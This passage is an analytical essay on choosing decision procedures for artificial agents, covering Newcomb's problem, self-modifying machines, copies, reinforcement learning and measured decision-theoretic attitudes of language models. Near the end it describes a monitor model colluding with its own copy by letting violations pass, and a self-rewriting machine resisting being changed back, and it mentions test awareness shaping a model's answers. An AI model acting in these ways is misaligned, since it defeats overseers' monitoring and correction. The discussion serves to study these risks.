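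It is less clear that Joyce's Rachel, who envies one-boxers but still takes both boxes, makes a mistake of this kind. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes Yudkowsky as calling his rule against such envy "part of how I define rationality". Rachel is irrational by that definition, but she doesn't share it. The post also questions whether it is rational to act on the dispositions one would wish to have.

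If Rachel has considered all this and stands by her choice, it isn't wrong by her own standards. A realist can say that she may still be wrong, just as someone who reasons carefully from a false premise may be wrong. An anti-realist will answer that we have already described everything there is to know about her choice, and that people who say they would have taken one box are only reporting what they would do.

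## How should a reasoning procedure for an artificial agent be chosen?

A designer can choose an artificial agent's reasoning procedure without first settling which choices are rational. Causal decision theory (CDT) can be understood as a criterion of rightness, on which an act is rational only if no other available act has better expected effects. It can also be understood as a procedure, a program that estimates the effects of each available act and performs the one with the best expected effects. Someone who accepts the criterion need not install the procedure, because building a machine is itself an act, and building one that follows a different rule may have better expected effects. They can therefore build a machine that takes one box in Newcomb's problem while judging that choice irrational.

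Some people who lean towards CDT favor a different theory for AI systems. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reportedly thinks that the disagreement is mostly about which question decision theory should answer, and that updateless theories are clearly better suited to building AI than CDT or EDT.

Some defenders of FDT resist separating the criterion for a right decision from the procedure for making one. They argue that the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator, so what makes a decision good shouldn't depend on whether a brain or a chip makes it. This counts against having one theory for people and another for machines, but the distinction between criterion and procedure applies to people as well. A doctor may do best to follow a checklist with every patient, even though some steps will be useless for some of them. One could also define a right act as one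 that would be selected by the procedure that does best over a whole lifetime. Anyone who adopts that definition still has to find the procedure, and may end up installing the same one as the causalist.

### Do the designer's goals supply the missing score?

Sjölander complains that many theorists hold strong opinions about which theory is best for Newcomb's problem without naming an objective measure for ranking the theories. The designer of an artificial agent seems able to name one. If she wants her machine to earn money, she can work out how much each design would earn and build the one that would earn the most.

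Suppose a designer's machine will face Newcomb's problem, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time will read the machine's finished code before deciding whether to put the million in the opaque box. A designer who follows CDT reasons that building a one-boxer will probably cause the predictor to put the million in the box, while one who follows EDT reasons that it would be strong evidence that the million will be there. Both calculate the same expected payoffs and build a one-boxer.

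Now suppose the predictor filled the box last week, after studying the designer and forecasting which machine she would build. For the causalist, the probability of a full box is now some fixed p that her design can't change:

| | CDT designer expects | EDT designer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor reads the machine: build a one-boxer | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Predictor reads the machine: build a two-boxer | $11,000 | $11,000 |
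| Predictor read the designer: build a one-boxer | p × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Predictor read the designer: build a two-boxer | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |

The causalist designer builds a two-boxer, while the evidentialist still builds a one-boxer. The two designers have the same goal and agree about how each machine will behave, but each designer now faces Newcomb's problem herself, and her goal doesn't determine how she should choose.

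In the first case the designers agree because a machine's code affects both what it does and what others expect of it. One reader of *Decision Theory Anti-realism* pointed out that unless a robot car's software is a tangle of neural networks, we can inspect it and see exactly how the car decides, and that the code affects the world outside the car. The two designers will agree whenever choosing a design gives them no evidence about the world beyond what the design will cause. Each design's expected earnings are then a score that both designers can accept and that can rank the designs, whereas no score for single acts did both in Newcomb's problem.

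The condition can fail even when no predictor studies the designers. Imagine two companies that use the same tools, hire from the same universities and are each deciding whether their negotiating software should cooperate with the other's. If neither program can detect how the other was written, a causalist designer sees no benefit in writing a cooperative one, however similar the two design teams are. An evidentialist designer may write a cooperative one because she takes her own decision as evidence of what the other team will decide.

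How much this matters depends on how common such cases are. Suppose that some predictors read the machine, the rest read the designer beforehand, and the causalist must give her machine one fixed habit for both. With the same stakes as in the tournament, one-boxing gains $979,000 against the first kind and loses $1,000 against the second, so she chooses one-boxing as long as more than one predictor in 980 reads the machine. If the machine can tell the two kinds apart, however, she can do better by her own standard with one that one-boxes against the first kind and two-boxes against the second.

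### Machines that rewrite themselves

A machine that follows CDT would make the same choice as a causalist designer if it could rewrite its own code. Suppose it gets the chance on Monday. One predictor scanned it on Sunday and has already filled her boxes. Another will scan it on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the machine will choose from each predictor's boxes. By causal reasoning on Monday, code that takes one box from the second predictor is worth $990,000, while code that takes two is worth $11,000. New code can't change what is in the first predictor's boxes, so the machine prefers code that takes both of those. It therefore rewrites itself to take one box from any predictor who scans it after Monday and two boxes from any predictor who scanned it before.

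People call the result "Son of CDT". It differs from CDT because on Wednesday it leaves $1,000 behind for no causal benefit, and from updateless decision theory because an updateless agent would take one box from both predictors. Its choices depend on Monday's date, which matters only because that was when the machine could change its code. This is odd in the same way as Oesterheld and Conitzer's peppermint example, in which the right choice in Newcomb's problem depended on whether someone had thought about a sweet the day before. A causalist can reply that the date should matter, because it separates the predictions the machine could still influence from those it couldn't.

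The same machine becomes updateless about anything it learns later. Suppose that on Monday it hears about counterfactual mugging. Omega will toss the coin on Tuesday and will read the machine's code to predict whether it would pay. On Monday, installing code that pays has an expected value of $4,950, so the machine installs it, and on Wednesday it hands over $100 although it knows that the coin landed heads. If the coin had been tossed on Sunday and the machine had seen it land heads, it would have had no reason to install such code. A machine that follows EDT would make the same change before the toss.

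The machine can adopt the general rule "do whatever looks best from Monday's beliefs" without listing every future problem. It may prefer this to fixing its acts now if it expects to have more computing power later. Some people infer that updateless agents will become the norm, because they expect most machines that can modify themselves to make this change, and the successors of those machines to make most later decisions. If updating on one's evidence were the correct way to choose, it would be strange for almost no capable agent to do it.

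That most agents will refuse to update is weak evidence that refusing is correct. Those later agents refuse because an earlier agent bound them, expecting to profit. An agent that nobody has bound, and that doesn't expect to profit from binding itself over things it already knows, can keep using what it knows. A defender of updatelessness may answer that Monday is arbitrary. The machine would have made the same resolution a year earlier, from the beliefs it had then, if it had thought of it, so it should act as if it had. But an agent that accepts this argument has no obvious place to stop before it reaches beliefs that contain hardly any information. It can instead reject the argument on the grounds that, from where it now stands, there is no mistake to correct. The disagreement is about which standpoint to judge from, as it is in counterfactual mugging.

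The argument has two practical consequences for a designer. First, a machine that can rewrite itself may not keep the CDT or EDT its designer installs. Second, an updateless machine may keep any serious errors in its beliefs from the day it stops updating. It still responds to evidence, because its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, but it goes on weighing the possibilities by its old beliefs. Suppose that on that day it believed Omega's coin was fair, when both sides were heads. Even after it inspects the coin, its policy may require it to pay $100 each time for the sake of a tails result that could never have happened.

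### Many copies of one program

A company whose software runs in an unknown number of copies has to install a credence, or something that plays the same role, whereas a person thinking about the Sleeping Beauty problem can put off choosing one.

Suppose a company runs one copy of a program on quiet days and ten on busy days. Half of its days are busy, and no copy can tell which kind of day it is. Each copy can pay x for extra computing time that earns $1 on a busy day and nothing on a quiet one. If all copies buy, the average daily profit is

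½ × (−x) + ½ × 10(1 − x) = 5 − 5.5x

so buying pays at any price below 10/11, or about $0.91. A company that wants the most profit in total can write that limit into the program. (If it cared about the average result per copy, the limit would be $0.50.) Nobody at the company has to say how confident a copy should be that today is busy.

Problems arise when the program has to work out its own price limits because its designer can't foresee every purchase. As with Beauty's tickets, a program that combines SIA with EDT counts the extra copies twice. It will pay up to about $0.99, so at a price of $0.95 it loses the company an average of 22.5 cents a day. A program that gives a busy day a probability of 1/2 and follows CDT will pay no more than $0.50, so at a price of $0.80 the company misses an average profit of 60 cents a day. The designer needs a belief rule and a decision rule that fit each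 other and her goal, even if she agrees with DiGiovanni that this fit is a poor reason to believe anything.

She also has to write a goal that means the same thing to each copy, such as "Increase the company's profit." If she writes "Increase your own score," each copy has a different goal, and copies that follow CDT may then act against one another.

### What a reward signal builds in

Developers don't usually program a decision theory into a learning system. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different acts, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the acts that earned more. Whatever decision theory its behaviour fits is a result of this training.

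In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out what happens when other people respond to the learner's policy as well as to its acts. Their first example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and the drop in accidents on careful days probably outweighs the longer journeys. But once a careful model is common, drivers learn that it always gives way, and they cut in front of it. People have reportedly bullied timid cars like this. The results of the daily experiment are therefore correct for single days but misleading as a guide to which policy to adopt.

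Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes. The predictor knows how likely the learner is to take one box, and fills the opaque box with exactly that probability. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5:

| Chance that the learner takes one box | Average reward for one box | Average reward for both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
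| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Always taking one box is the best policy, but whatever policy the learner currently follows, it earns 5 more when it takes both boxes than when it takes one. A learner that keeps a running estimate of each act's reward and favours the act with the higher estimate therefore drifts towards taking both boxes. As it does so, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner's rewards fall from 10 to 5.

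In general, if such a learner keeps trying every act, ends up nearly always choosing the act with the highest estimate, and settles on a policy, then that policy must be ratifiable (each act it uses must still be the best one given the policy). Some causalists add this condition to CDT deliberately, but here it results from the learning process without anyone intending it. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in the table. The result also has an unwelcome consequence for copies. When a learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent who uses the same policy, the ratifiable policies are those in equilibrium with themselves, and in a prisoner's dilemma the only such policy is to defect.

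Ratifiable policies always exist if small changes in policy have only small effects on the environment. But a learner may settle on the worse of two ratifiable policies, or never settle on one. In one game, two players with the same policy each get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing b is ratifiable, since a player who switches alone gets nothing. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A learner that always picks the act it currently rates highest, apart from rare experiments, can never settle on that policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem in which a common kind of learner that does randomise between acts never settles on a policy either.

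Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce causalists. If the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise in a way that surprises him, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. One-boxing is then followed by large rewards and two-boxing by small ones, so the same learner learns to take one box. If the predictor instead tracks only the policy, an act drawn from that policy is no further evidence about the box, much as smoking was no further evidence of the lesion for someone who had noticed her urge. According to the paper, this second version is more realistic for AI, because a program can at least behave as if at random, while anyone who has its code can work out the probabilities.

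So the standard depends on the training method as well as the reward signal, because the method determines what varies while everything else stays fixed. Comparing acts under a nearly constant policy yields the standard that favours two-boxing in the table. A developer could instead install many different policies, let the predictor respond to each, and keep the one with the highest average reward, which would be one-boxing. Reducing experimentation is a cruder way to get a one-boxer, since a learner that stops trying alternatives can stay with one box but can equally stay with a bad act that it never compared with anything. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes up the result and tests a small agent that evaluates policies more directly. The agent plans by the lowest expected reward across a range of possible probabilities,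 which is a further standard that someone had to choose.

The learner's own estimates complicate the choice of procedure. Sjölander points out that an agent's model of the world exists before the agent acts and helps cause the act, so the facts about what agents do may come to match the model. In the table, the learner's estimates change its policy, the policy changes the predictor's behaviour, and that behaviour changes the rewards from which the learner makes new estimates.

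Sometimes a person or another program calculates an agent's reward. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents whose goal is to get a high score from an overseer who rates each act by its expected value. Whether the agent's decision theory or the overseer's describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who can't see into the opaque box and scores acts by EDT gives one-boxing 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000. An agent that follows CDT and wants only the score will take one box, because doing so causes the higher score. If the overseer instead waits until the boxes are open and gives one point for every dollar, the overseer's theory no longer affects the score, and the agent faces the original Newcomb's problem and chooses by its own theory.

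### What researchers have measured in language models

Researchers have begun to test what current systems do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes an evaluation based on a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems that Oesterheld and others published in 2024. Some questions measure capability, such as what CDT would recommend in a certain situation. Others measure attitude by describing a situation in which CDT and EDT disagree and asking what the model would do. In the original tests, models that did better on the capability questions tended to favor EDT on the attitude questions.

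Adherents of both theories can accept the capability score, because they agree about what each theory recommends and the score doesn't rank the theories. The attitude score measures which theory a model favors. More capable models' preference for EDT doesn't show that EDT is right, since the models may have learned their opinions from the same small body of writing as their predecessors. Surveys of philosophers should be treated with caution for the same reason.

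Anthropic found the same correlation in its recent models, and both scores also rose when a model used more computation before answering. But only the CDT and EDT answers to the questions were labelled, so the models might have been following a third theory. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it gave the FDT answer in 10. Its choices therefore matched what it thought FDT recommended in 100 of the 102 transcripts, and matched EDT in at most 92. This suggests that the apparent trend towards EDT may be a trend towards FDT, although no expert checked whether the model had FDT's recommendations right.

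One of the 12 was a version of XOR blackmail in which paying costs $100 million and the scandal costs $150 million. The model refused to pay, arguing that paying would only be "managing the news". It also recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they argue for refusing, and noted the expected answer. The transcript shows that the model can recall the literature, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do if such a letter arrived in the middle of its work. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced the answer.

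*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) looks at choices in games instead. It tests nine language models in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, telling each how similar it is to the other player on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected practically every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, and never at higher similarities. Each figure comes from only ten trials.

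The models' written reasoning helps to explain the spread. Some, such as GPT 5.4 mini, tended to treat the other player as a separate agent beyond their influence, as CDT would. Others read the score as the probability b that the other player would do the same as they did. They then needed to assume something about what happens otherwise, and the assumption matters. Take the smaller prizes from the twin dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while a lone cooperator gets nothing. If a player who doesn't copy me simply defects, the expected payoffs are

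Cooperate: 2b

Defect: 1

and cooperating is better once b is above 1/2. If a player who doesn't copy me does the opposite, defecting is worth b + 3(1 − b), and b has to be above 3/4. Most of the models that reasoned this way made the first assumption, but a few made the second.

Kundu and colleagues turned this style of reasoning into a definition of equilibrium. A shared strategy is stable if no player expects to gain by switching, given that each other player will switch with her with probability b. At b = 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the others' strategies as fixed. At b = 1, the players are exact copies and must play whichever shared strategy is best for them all. For values of b in between, a stable strategy among n players can fall short of the best shared one by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of payoffs. For b = 0.95, that is 5% with two players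 and 37% with ten, so the guarantee weakens quickly as groups grow. In their experiments, similarity also increased cooperation much less when more than two models played.

An automated judge found that models which cooperated were nearly always trying to maximise their own payoff and rarely mentioned the good of the group, so the score doesn't seem to have changed their goals. But the cooperation was unreliable. Some models cooperated less when the same information was presented as a measure of difference rather than similarity. Three cooperated after hearing only that a score existed but wasn't available. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise. A model with a settled decision theory would have had no reason to do that, unless it was mistaken about what the number meant.

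Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning may push models towards CDT, since many methods select acts that cause high reward, yet its own models lean towards EDT when asked. Their answers may come from the text they first learned from, or their training may have contained few situations in which the theories differ. A model may also endorse EDT in conversation but act as CDT recommends when it is working for a reward, and questionnaires can't distinguish between these three possibilities.

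A designer might not want her models to cooperate with one another. Anthropic notes that models disposed towards evidential decision theory (EDT) might do so without communicating. That disposition could help others to cooperate with them, but it could also make it harder to use such a model to monitor its own copies. A monitor might let a violation pass because it expects its copy to do the same for it. The two copies would then score well if judged by the rewards they collected, but badly if judged by the designer's goals.

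### Four options for a designer

If no one chooses a procedure, training will still produce some pattern of behaviour. A designer who wants more control could try to install a single theory, but she would presuppose either that it is correct or that she can live with its mistakes. A machine that follows orthodox CDT buys boxes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, one that follows EDT pays the sender of the XOR letter, and one that refuses to update may keep making sacrifices for possibilities it has already ruled out. FDT avoids the first two mistakes, but because the theory is unfinished, a program labelled "FDT" would contain its programmers' guesses about which other processes depend on its algorithm. Installing one theory does let outsiders predict the machine's behaviour and test it against known cases.

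A less ambitious approach is to require particular behaviour, such as refusing to reward blackmail. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT can all want a machine that refuses, provided that blackmailers respond to the finished machine, so the designer doesn't have to say why refusing is rational. She still has to consider how often blackmailers mistake refusers for payers. In the earlier example, refusing cost less on average only because the blackmailer made this mistake with fewer than 0.1% of refusers. At 1%, a machine that always refused would lose an average of $10,000, against $1,000 for one that paid. A designer might still want it to refuse, because every payment encourages blackmailers to threaten someone else, but that reason comes from her goals.

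Rules of this kind also have to say what counts as blackmail. A parking fine comes with a threat to take more money from people who don't pay, so a machine that never gave in to threats would cause problems for its owner. The rules also don't cover every case. The wording effects in Kundu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model trained to behave well under one description of a problem may behave differently under another. A company might also require a behaviour of copies that work together but need to forbid it in copies that check each other's work.

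Hedging between decision theories may not produce a compromise between them. The Evidentialist's Wager implies that an altruistic machine with a small credence in EDT would usually do what EDT recommends, which might surprise a designer who included that credence only out of caution. The machine's behaviour would also depend on its estimate of how many agents like itself exist, which neither it nor the designer can check. The designer would have to choose a scale for comparing the theories' stakes too, and that choice would do much to determine how the machine behaves.

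The last option is to leave the question open and let people, or the machine, reflect on it later. This appeals to people who think a correct theory is still to be found, and to people who only want to know what they would endorse after more thought. It presupposes that more thought will improve the answer and that the machine's provisional rule won't distort the reasoning that guides the reflection. The machine needs a provisional rule because it will have to act in the meantime and others will already be predicting its behaviour. Designers could limit the harm from a bad provisional rule by keeping early decisions small and reversible, and by requiring a few behaviours that followers of several theories support.

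They would also have to stop the machine from settling the question by itself. A machine that starts with CDT and can rewrite its code has a reason to rewrite it as early as possible, because more predictors will have scanned it each day it waits. It would replace its provisional rule with Son of CDT long before anyone had finished reflecting. It would then have reason to resist being changed back whenever the change would be worse by the standards it had when it wrote the new code.
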